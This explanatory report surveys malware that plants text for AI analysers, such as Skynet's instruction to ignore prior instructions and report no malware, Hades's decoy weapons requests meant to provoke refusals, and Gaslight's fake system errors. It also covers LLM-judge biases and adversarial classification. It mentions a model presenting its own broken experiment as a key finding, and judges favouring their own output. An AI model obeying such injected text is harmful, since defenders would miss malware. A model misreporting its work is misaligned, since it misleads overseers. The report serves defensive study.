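In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a program that its author had named Skynet. It looked for private keys and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor, but Check Point thought it was an experiment or an isolated component because it only printed the data it collected. It also contained a plain-English passage instructing any language model reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

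Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models. Both continued the analysis without giving the false verdict. This clumsily worded passage failed in one set-up, but two attempts are too few to conclude much about the technique. A passage that worked in one attempt out of three would fail twice in a row about 44% of the time. Check Point could only speculate about whether the author had seriously expected the passage to work.

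Check Point expected many more attempts because malware authors had responded to sandboxes by developing hundreds of ways to evade them. Skynet itself contained several checks for virtual machines.

FRUITSHELL may have come before Skynet, and Fetterman identifies it as the first malware of this kind. It is a short script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A comment at the top, which the computer ignores when running the script, falsely describes it as harmless arithmetic that AI systems don't need to analyse. Fetterman's samples go back to January 2025, which would make FRUITSHELL several months older than Skynet. Google's threat researchers also reported its use in real attacks.

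In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. This shows that attackers thought the comment was worth copying, but not that it worked. Copying two lines takes almost no effort, and spammers had kept adding random dictionary words to their messages even though the words often made the messages easier to catch.

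The Hacker News (2025) reported an early case in which the added text backfired. A package in npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool. Developers had downloaded it 18,988 times. The package contained an unused line of text assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. Koi Security, which discovered the package, says its scanner flagged it because of that line.

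The line may not predate FRUITSHELL and Skynet, even though the uploader first published the package in February 2024. Koi found the line in version 1.2.1, and attackers can add such text to a later version of a package.

### Hades and the attempt to provoke a refusal

Hades is a 2026 wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals software developers' passwords and keys and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes six infected packages that appeared within a minute on 8 June in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. SecurityWeek reports 471 malicious items across PyPI and npm.

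In the packages that Raj examined, the file that started the malware opened with a 99-line comment containing fake system instructions and a request for help with making biological and nuclear weapons. The computer skips the comment when it runs the file, and the malicious code starts on line 101.

The comment's position at the top of the file matters because the file is about 5.4 million bytes long. That is more than a million tokens at roughly four bytes per token, so a scanner may well send a model only the beginning. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, such scanners may never reach the malware, and the comment could make a model refuse the task, confuse it, or lead it to classify the file too early.

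Analysts disagree somewhat about the purpose of the comment. The analysis that Schneier quotes lists refusal first among the possible effects. StepSecurity, a company that protects software development systems, describes an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Raj thinks the attackers wanted to pollute the part of the file that AI tools read first. The campaign produced many packages, so the analysts may have seen different versions, and one comment can serve several purposes. To get a clean report, an attacker needs the model to follow the instruction, whereas a refusal depends on the model's safety training working as its developers intended.

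There is little evidence that the comment had any effect. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, mentions a user's informal test in which Anthropic's model Fable paused the chat, but calls the test unscientific. This is much weaker evidence than the headline suggests. A paused chat shows that such text can interrupt a conversation, but not that any security product let the malware through.

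Raj's employer, Endor Labs, had all six packages quarantined within 30 minutes despite the comment. Raj points out that the attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that normal Python developers don't use for this purpose. A defender can notice this without asking a language model to read the code.

Prompt injection against malware analysis was at least a year old when The Hacker News (2026) reported that others had called the technique in Hades novel. Attempts to provoke a refusal had also appeared earlier in the same malware family. Dataminr, a threat-monitoring company, found that what was said to be Shai-Hulud's source code, published on 12 May 2026, contained strings meant to make Anthropic's models refuse.

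UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group with different aims, later tried the same approach. ESET found a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon in a script the group had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that downloads further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and inferred that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. UAC-0099 had also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks.

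*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) rightly calls this an attempt to manipulate safety filters. *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (BugsToday, 2026) adds that public reports name no model or security product that the technique has bypassed.

### What a refusal does to triage

How much harm a refusal does depends on what the rest of the system does next. For malicious files that reach the model, the share that gets through is

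share missed = c + r × a

where c is the share that the model wrongly calls harmless, r is the share that it refuses to judge, and a is the share of refused files that the system lets through anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 5% and that a decoy comment makes the model refuse 40% of the files. If the system treats every refusal as a pass, it misses 45% of the malware. If it sends every refusal to an analyst who judges correctly, it misses 5%, but someone has to examine 40 of every 100 malicious files by hand.

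The second outcome is much better, but it can still help attackers. Cisco Talos warns in a newsletter of 27 August 2026 that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that waiting for a person may give attackers the time they need. ESET also expects attackers to steer AI systems towards steps that require human approval, purely to cause delay.

Language models can refuse to triage a file even when no attacker has tried to provoke a refusal, because malware analysis is full of material that looks dangerous. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. An operator who sees a refusal therefore can't assume the file contains a decoy.

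### Gaslight's false error messages

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes a macOS program it calls Gaslight, which tries to make the language model reading it give up (*macOS.Gaslight*, 2026). The program gives an attacker remote control of a Mac and can steal browser data, command histories and the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

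The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of 38 fabricated system messages. Some report expired credentials, insufficient memory, a full disk or operations that keep failing, and others warn of security problems in the analysis itself. SentinelLABS concludes that the malware's author wanted the messages to make a model stop, cut its analysis short or refuse.

The approach suits a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. Such a model receives real error messages in the same way as the contents of the file, and stopping is often the sensible response to a full disk. Gaslight's author also formatted the block to resemble the markers that an analysis system might use to separate its own messages from the file. If this works, the model mistakes the false messages for ones from the system that runs it. Unlike Skynet's author, who had asked a model to disobey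 its operator, Gaslight's author gave it apparent reasons to stop that an obedient model might accept.

SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on any model and gives no success rate. It examined the program without running it, so its report is good evidence of what the program contains but not of how the messages affect a model. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, therefore overstates the evidence.

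SentinelLABS also notes that the conventional scanners on VirusTotal still did not detect the file on 23 June, a month after it was uploaded. That doesn't support the headline either, because the false messages target language models, not those scanners. Apple's built-in malware protection did recognise the file, but only by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte is altered.

SentinelLABS, which discovered Gaslight, names Skynet, Hades and the leaked Shai-Hulud code as earlier public cases of malware that targeted AI analysis. Gaslight was new in imitating an analysis system through dozens of messages, where those cases had used a single block of text. The order of publication can be misleading, though, because the Gaslight file reached VirusTotal on 22 May, before the Hades packages of 8 June.

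### PromptMink and the choice of packages

Attackers can also write text aimed at coding agents, which are language models that write and change programs. A coding agent may add existing packages to a project. If it reads a package's documentation to decide whether the package is suitable, whoever writes the documentation can influence the decision.

PromptMink, a family of malicious packages named by the security company ReversingLabs, appears to use this method. Rizzo's *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network* attributes PromptMink to North Korean attackers who target cryptocurrency developers, and describes it as a program, generated by a language model, that steals wallet keys and other secrets. Blockport's *Famous Chollima used Claude Opus to push PromptMink* reports ReversingLabs' finding that the group had adapted its tools to target AI coding assistants. The attackers wrote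 long documentation for their packages, a practice ReversingLabs calls "LLM Optimization abuse", presumably by analogy with the tricks websites use to rank higher in search results.

Long documentation also appeals to human developers, and attackers can produce it with language models with almost no effort, so its length alone doesn't show whom they were targeting. To show that the documentation worked, researchers would have to compare how often agents choose the same package with and without it. The size of the campaign isn't enough to show this. Rizzo's company, Panther, found more than 50 malicious packages in over 100 public code repositories, but that count covers three families of malware, and the attackers also promoted their work on social media.

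Unlike the texts in Skynet and Gaslight, PromptMink's documentation doesn't need to contain any instruction or false system message. Good documentation used to be a reasonable sign that someone maintained a package with care, but it is a poor sign now that a language model can write it in minutes.

### How often the technique works

Fetterman published the best available measurement on 8 October 2026. Cisco Talos had collected 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis, from four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The most successful techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

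This rate is far higher than Skynet's failure would suggest, but it covers only the best techniques, and the others presumably did worse. It also applies to single runs. A language model can respond differently to the same file from one run to the next, so an operator might repeat the analysis. If three runs each had an independent 35% chance of going wrong, all three would go wrong only about 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher because the runs aren't independent, since the same model reads the same text each time.

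For most attackers, a technique that works a third of the time and takes a few lines of text is well worth adding, provided it doesn't make the file easier to find. The Koi case shows that the added text can make a file easier to find. Even if the text steers the model, another check may still stop the file. Fetterman calls the technique low-effort but inconsistent, which is a fair summary of the evidence so far.

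Attackers can also try to stop the model from reaching the malicious code. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated a short stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. Whatever the phrase means, if it takes up five tokens, 40,000 repetitions fill 200,000 tokens, which may be all that a scanner allows for one file.

### Whether this is a shortcut

Several of these texts seem to fit the definition of a shortcut feature. A request for weapon designs, an error message or a confident assurance of safety does not show whether the code below it steals passwords. If a model changes its verdict when an attacker adds such a text without changing the code, the model is giving weight to subject matter, format or tone, none of which indicates what the code does. Presentation can similarly sway language models that grade other work.

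A model could plausibly have learned to trust such text because most comments in ordinary code describe the code fairly accurately, and most messages that look like system messages do come from the system. Both correlations are useful unless an attacker writes the text. The malware reports don't test this explanation.

Refusals illustrate Arp and colleagues' point that a correlation can be valid for one purpose and spurious for another. Text about building nuclear weapons is a sound reason to refuse someone who wants to build one, but not to stop examining a script that includes such text as a decoy.

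The main argument against calling this a shortcut is that a prompt injection can change the task itself. A good word lowers a message's spam score, but the filter still estimates how likely the message is to be spam, whatever words it contains. An instruction in a malware sample can lead a language model to answer a different question from the one the analyst asked. On this view, which ESET's account supports, the fault is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

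Shortcuts and injected instructions need different remedies. Developers can weaken a shortcut by balancing the training data, for instance by including as many harmless files with a certain comment as malicious ones, which would teach a model that the comment is uninformative. But a model can't learn to ignore everything that looks like an instruction, because it still has to follow its operator's instructions, which are also text. The operator's text differs from the attacker's in who wrote it, and an attacker can imitate the operator's wording and format. Better training can still help, as the failure of Skynet's crude passage against two models suggests, but it may not solve the problem.

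Only some of these attacks depended on a model mistaking data for instructions. Skynet did, and so did Gaslight, less openly. A perfect boundary between data and instructions would defeat both. FRUITSHELL's comment is mostly a false description, which could mislead even a model that correctly treated the comment as part of the file. PromptMink's documentation doesn't rely on confusion about instructions either. FRUITSHELL and PromptMink are much closer to the good words added to spam.

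A weapons request embedded in malware can provoke a refusal in two ways. The model may treat the request as a question from its user, confusing data with instructions. Some AI providers also run separate filters over the text, and a filter that reacts to a forbidden subject wherever it appears would block the analysis even if the model correctly treated the request as part of the malware sample. That filter would be relying on a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and making the model better at separating data from instructions would not help.

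### What the reports recommend

The most common advice is to treat everything in a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. StepSecurity recommends strictly isolating the file's text from the model's instructions. This makes injection harder but doesn't rule it out, because current models can't reliably separate the two. SentinelLABS goes further and advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely.

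FRUITSHELL, Hades and GuardBreaker put their messages in comments, which software can remove before a model sees the code without changing what the code does. The messages in Skynet and Gaslight are harder to remove because they were stored among the strings of a compiled program, where other strings, such as network addresses, may be important evidence.

Defenders can also search for the text, as Cisco Talos does. A harmless program rarely has a reason to reassure an AI scanner, so such text is a strong warning sign. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because it must be in plain text, but this is somewhat optimistic. A search for FRUITSHELL's comment finds exact copies, but another malware author can use different words. Some harmless files, such as examples written for security training, also contain similar text.

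Conventional checks remain useful because the added text doesn't hide the malicious code from them. The analysis Schneier quotes lists several that still work on Hades, including searches for known patterns, measures of randomness and rules based on behaviour. Some of these checks also rely on weak clues. Raj recommends using the worm's unusual upload tool to detect future versions, but the attackers can switch to a normal tool.

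BugsToday advises that a refusal should trigger escalation and never count as approval. Cisco Talos also wants security teams to set their own safeguards and be able to suspend particular ones when authorised, which AI providers' fixed filters don't allow. This would reduce unnecessary refusals, and it seems reasonable for a team whose daily work involves dangerous material. It wouldn't help against false error messages like Gaslight's, but the surrounding software can check those without a language model, for example by testing whether a disk is full.

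An operator can also limit what a deceived model can do. Before testing Skynet, Check Point made sure that its model had no access it could use to cause harm. Coding agents need some of that access to be useful, so the advice for them concerns what they install. Blockport reports that ReversingLabs recommends auditing newly added packages, verifying who owns them and inspecting their source code. If another language model inspects the code, it will read the attacker's text too.

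## Language models as judges of code and of answers

Language models also judge work that nobody wrote to deceive them. An LLM judge may choose between two fixes for a program, mark exam answers or review research papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

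A judge relies on a shortcut feature if its verdict depends on something unrelated to the quality of the work, such as which of two answers comes first. Researchers can test for this by changing only that and checking whether the verdict changes.

### VulDeePecker and buffer sizes

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. One kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Arp and colleagues examined 39,757 code snippets from VulDeePecker's dataset that concern buffer errors. About 74% of them were labelled safe. The researchers noticed that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe snippets:

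| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in safe snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

The sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 are strong clues, but they occur only 242 times in total, so they can't explain much of a detector's success. VulDeePecker couldn't use the exact sizes anyway. Its preprocessing replaces every number with a placeholder such as INT1 and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens.

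To see what the network used instead, Arp and colleagues estimated how much each token contributed to its decisions. INT1 was among the ten most important tokens in 70.8% of the snippets, and an opening bracket was in 61.1%. Placeholders like INT1 often replaced buffer sizes. The researchers concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts, though they found the estimates hard to interpret.

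A comparison with a simpler model supports that conclusion. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on short sequences of tokens, with no information about where each sequence occurred in the snippet. VulDeePecker had 18 times as many parameters. When both models raised false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, the simpler model caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%.

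Short fragments of code were therefore enough to do well on this dataset. That is suspicious because whether data fit into a buffer depends on the sizes of both, and preparing the dataset had often removed those sizes. In those cases, neither model could have determined whether the data fit.

### Comments and names that leave the code unchanged

Arp and colleagues could count the artefacts in VulDeePecker's training data, but a general-purpose language model learns from too much text to check that way. Researchers instead edit the code the model reviews and see whether its verdict changes.

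Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, did this with 2,000 solutions to beginners' programming problems. For each of five programming languages, they chose 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions and deleted all the comments. They asked six language models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each program was correct, then asked again after making one of six changes that did not affect what the program did. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on Python code:

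| Change to the code | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| An added function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

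The researchers added the "correct code" comment to correct and incorrect programs alike, so it gave no evidence of whether a program was correct. Yet GPT-4o accepted more programs of both kinds when the comment was present. Without the comment, it accepted about 169 of 200 correct programs and 74 of 200 incorrect ones, so 70% of the accepted programs were correct. With the comment, it accepted about 184 correct and 98 incorrect programs, and 65% of the accepted programs were correct. Like the false description in FRUITSHELL, the comment could mislead the judge without giving it any instruction.

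Overall accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, because GPT-4o also accepted more correct programs, which offset many of its new errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the comment raised accuracy on Python from about 72% to 74%, since that judge had been rejecting too many correct programs. But it also raised the share of incorrect programs that Claude accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%. Anyone testing a judge for bias therefore needs to look at correct and incorrect work separately.

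Some cues had small or inconsistent effects. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four of the languages, the comment implying an expert changed the results by at most 4.5 percentage points, and not always in the same direction, although Moon and colleagues list authoritative statements among the cues that typically make judges more lenient. The unused function made GPT-4o accept fewer correct programs but Gemini accept more.

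Misleading comments did the most harm. They reduced the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. A human reviewer would also object to a comment that misdescribes the code, but the judge only had to decide whether the program solved the problem.

Random variable names made the judges accept more incorrect programs, and the effect grew with the length of the names. The judges may have relied on long names as a sign of sophistication, which would be a shortcut. But meaningless names also make code harder to follow, so the judges may have found fewer faults. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

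Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the biases. Running tests gives a reviewer evidence that comments and names can't affect, but Moon and colleagues focused on the common case where no tests are available.

### Order, length and claims of authority

When a judge compares two answers, the easiest property to isolate is their order. The researcher shows each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and calculates:

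order gap = P(picks the better answer | it comes first) − P(picks the better answer | it comes second)

Suppose a hypothetical judge picks the better answer in 85 of 100 pairs when that answer comes first, but in only 65 when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 75%, and its order gap is 20 points. Swapping the order changes the verdict in at least 20 of the 100 pairs. A user can run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie when the verdicts differ, which removes the advantage of coming first.

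Swapping the order of the answers doesn't control for length or style, since a long answer is still long when it comes second. To isolate their effects, researchers have to change the length or style of one answer without changing its quality, which is difficult because a longer explanation may be better.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) avoided this difficulty by leaving the answers unchanged and adding notes about them. Three judges compared pairs of code samples, one good and one bad, from three tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. The notes described one sample as, for instance, more detailed in its reasoning, more confident in tone or closer to an expert handbook. The study tested twelve cues, including the order of the samples, one at a time.

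Notes about reasoning, authority, refinement, tone and length had large effects on the two small open models tested, across all three tasks. As with the "correct code" comment, a note made the judges more accurate when it favoured the better code and much less accurate when it favoured the worse code.

The third judge was one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its accuracy on tests changed most when a note drew attention to irrelevant qualities such as rich formatting and trivia, falling from 77.46% to 62.51%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

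Some of these notes are fairer tests of bias than others. Formatting and trivia are irrelevant to whether code works. But if the person running a comparison says that one version is "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness", a judge can reasonably treat that as evidence. The notes were also part of the judge's instructions, which a model should normally trust more than a comment in the code. The study shows that judges respond strongly to such claims, but some of what it calls bias may be justified trust.

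There is also less evidence about judges of prose than about judges of code. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research which found that length, order and expressions of uncertainty affected how models judged ordinary answers. That research predates the current models, and we can't tell from the two newer studies how large the effects are now.

The small general-purpose model gave a verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time, compared with about 99% for the model specialised in code. An evaluation that silently dropped the cases without a valid verdict would measure the judge's accuracy on an unrepresentative sample.

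### Preference for one's own work

A model that usually prefers its own work isn't necessarily biased, because its work may be better. Measuring self-preference requires an independent judgement of the same pairs:

self-preference = P(model prefers its own work) − P(independent graders prefer that work)

Suppose that human experts compare 100 pairs of reports, one in each pair by a model and the other by a person, and prefer the model's report in 40. If the model prefers its own report in 65, its self-preference is 25 percentage points. A second model should then judge the same pairs. If it prefers the first model's report in 62, most of the difference reflects a preference that the two models share rather than favouritism towards the first model's own work.

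The research group Epoch AI tested six current models on its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Models preferred their own output to better human work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

One possible reason is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the author. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that misses this flaw when writing a report is unlikely to notice it when grading one. It would then prefer its own flawed report without knowing who wrote it or relying on its style.

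Zhao and colleagues instead told a judge that its own model family had produced one of the candidates, which isolates the effect of a claim about authorship. Removing names from the answers would eliminate this effect, but it wouldn't help if the judge misses the same errors as the model that wrote the answer.

King and Worthington found that AI-written reviews of research articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' independent comparison matters because the AI judge's preference alone might have looked like favouritism.

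Other comparisons of reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. How often a fair judge would prefer AI text therefore depends on the task and the models, and can't be assumed to be 50%.

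Self-preference also seems to vary in size. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. They were no better at recognising an author's character when the author belonged to their own family. Stories have no agreed standard of correctness, so this result doesn't contradict Epoch's finding about professional work. It suggests that a judge's general preferences can affect scores more than its preference for its own family.

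### Getting an easy question right every time

A judge also needs to give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Zhao and colleagues measure this by running identical comparisons twice and counting how often the verdicts agree. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. A stricter test repeats each question and also varies its irrelevant details.

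Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied such a test to models answering questions. This Google benchmark contains 136 families of four questions each. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The answer may differ too. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, and calculated the probability that four randomly chosen attempts at a question would all be right:

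question score = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct attempts out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. Multiplying the four question scores gives the family score, which is the chance of getting all 16 attempts right. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It gets 23 of 24 attempts right, or 96%, but the fourth question scores 5/15, so the family score is 33%.

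| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models had the highest family scores, averaging 85.8%. Scores inevitably fall when a model has to succeed 16 times. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the models would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. They did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. In most of the families that a strong model failed, it only ever got one question wrong.

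The benchmark's questions are simple for people, but they are not typical simple questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed during development. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, which is below the leading models' single-attempt scores. The researchers did not test whether people would answer the same question consistently.

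Most of the errors would matter little to a judge that reads only text, because 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, often miscounted objects. On the text-only families, the top nine models got all 16 attempts right between 83% and 97% of the time.

In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the condition the answer depends on. This closely resembles a shortcut, because the riddle's familiar wording usually indicates the right answer. A judge with the same habit might also accept the textbook answer.

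### Judges with an answer key

Kelly and colleagues also used an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to mark every response in their own study. They gave it the correct answer or a marking scheme, along with detailed rules on which forms of an answer to accept. A response's length or confident tone has less chance to bias a judge that only compares the response with a reference than one that must work out the correct answer itself.

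Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then checked the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as potentially correct or defensible. This is good evidence that the first judge rarely marked a correct answer wrong. But the check did not cover the answers marked right, so it provides no estimate of how often the first judge accepted a wrong answer.

The researchers also gave Claude the harder task of identifying why each answer was wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, and the two judges assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. They agreed less on how close the answers were to correct. Claude classified 40% of the failures as near misses, and Gemini classified 32% that way.

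Each judge assessed its own company's models among others, so favouritism was possible, but there was no sign of it in the judgements of hedging (expressing doubt or giving alternative answers). Claude found hedging in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Gemini found less hedging overall but ranked the companies in the same order. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because two models may share a bias.

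### Whether newer models are better judges

Newer models answer more consistently. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 attempts right in 49.7% of the families, while its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. Fewer refusals explain only about two percentage points of this gain. On the same measure, OpenAI's Astra improved from 83.4% in version 6 to 92.4% in version 6.2. A judge built on one of the newer models should make fewer erratic mistakes, although the benchmark didn't test judging directly.

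Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it. Correcting for quality is especially important here, because a more capable model will more often be right to prefer its own work. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output even to better human work.

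It is unclear whether the effects of comments, names and order have shrunk. Moon and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably more resistant, but all six of their judges are now old. Zhao and colleagues' newer study used different cues and tasks, so comparing the two studies' figures wouldn't show a trend. The large effect on their GPT judge shows that the problem wasn't confined to small models.

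A judge's reliability can also depend on how much reasoning its operator allows. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 attempts right in 67.6% of the families at its highest setting but only 35.3% at its lowest. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference was just 2.5 percentage points. An operator who tests a judge at a high setting and then runs it at a lower one may get much less consistent results than the tests suggested.

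## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers found most of the shortcuts in this history by looking for them, and only some are known to have helped an attacker. The table compares the main cases. "None known" in the table does not mean that none occurred.

| Case and feature | Where the correlation came from | Who found it | Finder's access | Use by real attackers | Repair |
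|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters: words typical of legitimate mail | Sales pitches use a narrower vocabulary | Filter developers, spammers, researchers | Guesswork or test messages | Yes | Retraining, sender reputation |
| 1999 DARPA traffic: TTL, sender's address | Attacks came from separate machines | Mahoney and Chan | Dataset | None known | Mixing in real traffic |
| CIC-IDS2017 traffic: TTL | Attacks came from outside the test network | Jacobs and colleagues | Dataset and published model | None known | Corrected flows and labels, but the same machines |
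| DREBIN: Google Play address | Harmless and malicious apps came from different markets | Arp and colleagues | Dataset and weights | None known | Taking both from one market |
| Chrome's phishing filter: wording, links, page structure | Google's collection of pages, details unpublished | Liang and colleagues | Copy of the filter | None known | Added image classifier |
| Commercial phishing detector: usual look of a logo | Phishing pages copy logos (mostly real evidence) | Phishers | Probably none | Yes, though intent is uncertain | Analysts check uncertain pages |
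| Sandbox-trained malware detectors: installed programs, short traces | Sandbox set-up, and malware that stops early | Kaya and colleagues | Traces and models | None known for these clues | Training on real machines (partial) |
| Cylance: text from a game | Probably training against false alarms on games | Ashkenazy and Zini | Copy of the product | None known, but similar padding occurred | Patch, not publicly tested on the business edition |
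| LLM triage: reassuring comments, false errors | Not established | Malware authors | Unknown | Yes | Isolating file text, escalating refusals |
| LLM judges: comment calling code correct | Not established | Moon and colleagues | Queries | None known | None shown to work |

In the cases with documented real-world use, attackers could start by guessing what would fool the detector, such as adding ordinary words to make spam look legitimate or blurring a logo to make it harder to recognise. Finding most of the shortcuts with no known use required a dataset, a model's weights or a dismantled product. But guessable tricks are also the easiest for investigators to spot, so this pattern may partly reflect which attacks get noticed.

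### When a shortcut becomes exploitable

An attacker can exploit a shortcut when four conditions hold:

1. The attacker controls the feature. Spammers choose their words freely, but they can't simply choose a good reputation for their mail server.
2. Changing the feature leaves the attack working. Adding game text to malware does, whereas slowing down a flood of traffic weakens the flood.
3. The feature carries enough weight in the decision. Changing three suspicious bytes barely affected the VPN classifier, because it had other clues.
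4. The attacker can guess or observe the effect. Spammers who added random dictionary words guessed wrongly.

Attackers can usually change a shortcut feature without breaking the attack, which is often not true of real evidence. They have more control over some features than others. For example, they can buy an old domain or open accounts at a respected mail service, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost.

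### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put those costs into a game between a classifier and an attacker. The attacker has a malicious input x and can turn it into another input x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Getting past the classifier is worth a fixed gain G. The attacker picks the cheapest x′ that the classifier labels harmless, and makes the change only if

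c(x, x′) < G

A spammer therefore stops altering a message once the changes would cost more sales than delivery brings in.

The classifier can anticipate this. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after attack) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the attacker would turn into x′

An attacker who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes the old filter. Messages that only just pass it therefore become suspicious.

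Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes spam filter with one designed to account for an attacker adding words, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker lost 1 point for each word added and gained 20 for each spam message that got through. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The other filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

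These results favour the defence because the simulated attacker behaved exactly as the filter assumed and each side knew the other's costs, whereas real spammers don't disclose theirs.

When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. The good words the attacker used most became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as good. Once the attacker dropped them, the filter treated them as good again, and its performance alternated between two levels. They proved that a stable outcome exists in the special case where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but left open whether one exists in general.

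### Minimum evasion cost

The attacker's decision in this game depends on the minimum evasion cost, the price of the cheapest change that works:

MEC(x) = the smallest c(x, x′) over all x′ that the detector labels harmless

Features usually differ in how hard they are for an attacker to change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) adds that raising a feature's value may be harder or easier than lowering it. For example, adding a web address to an app is easier than removing one that the app needs.

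Suppose a malicious app scores 1.4 above a detector's threshold, and its developer can make the following changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Change to the app | Reduction in score | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Add the app store's address | 1.6 | 1 |
| Add names from a common code library | 0.9 | 1 |
| Add screen names from a popular app | 0.8 | 1 |
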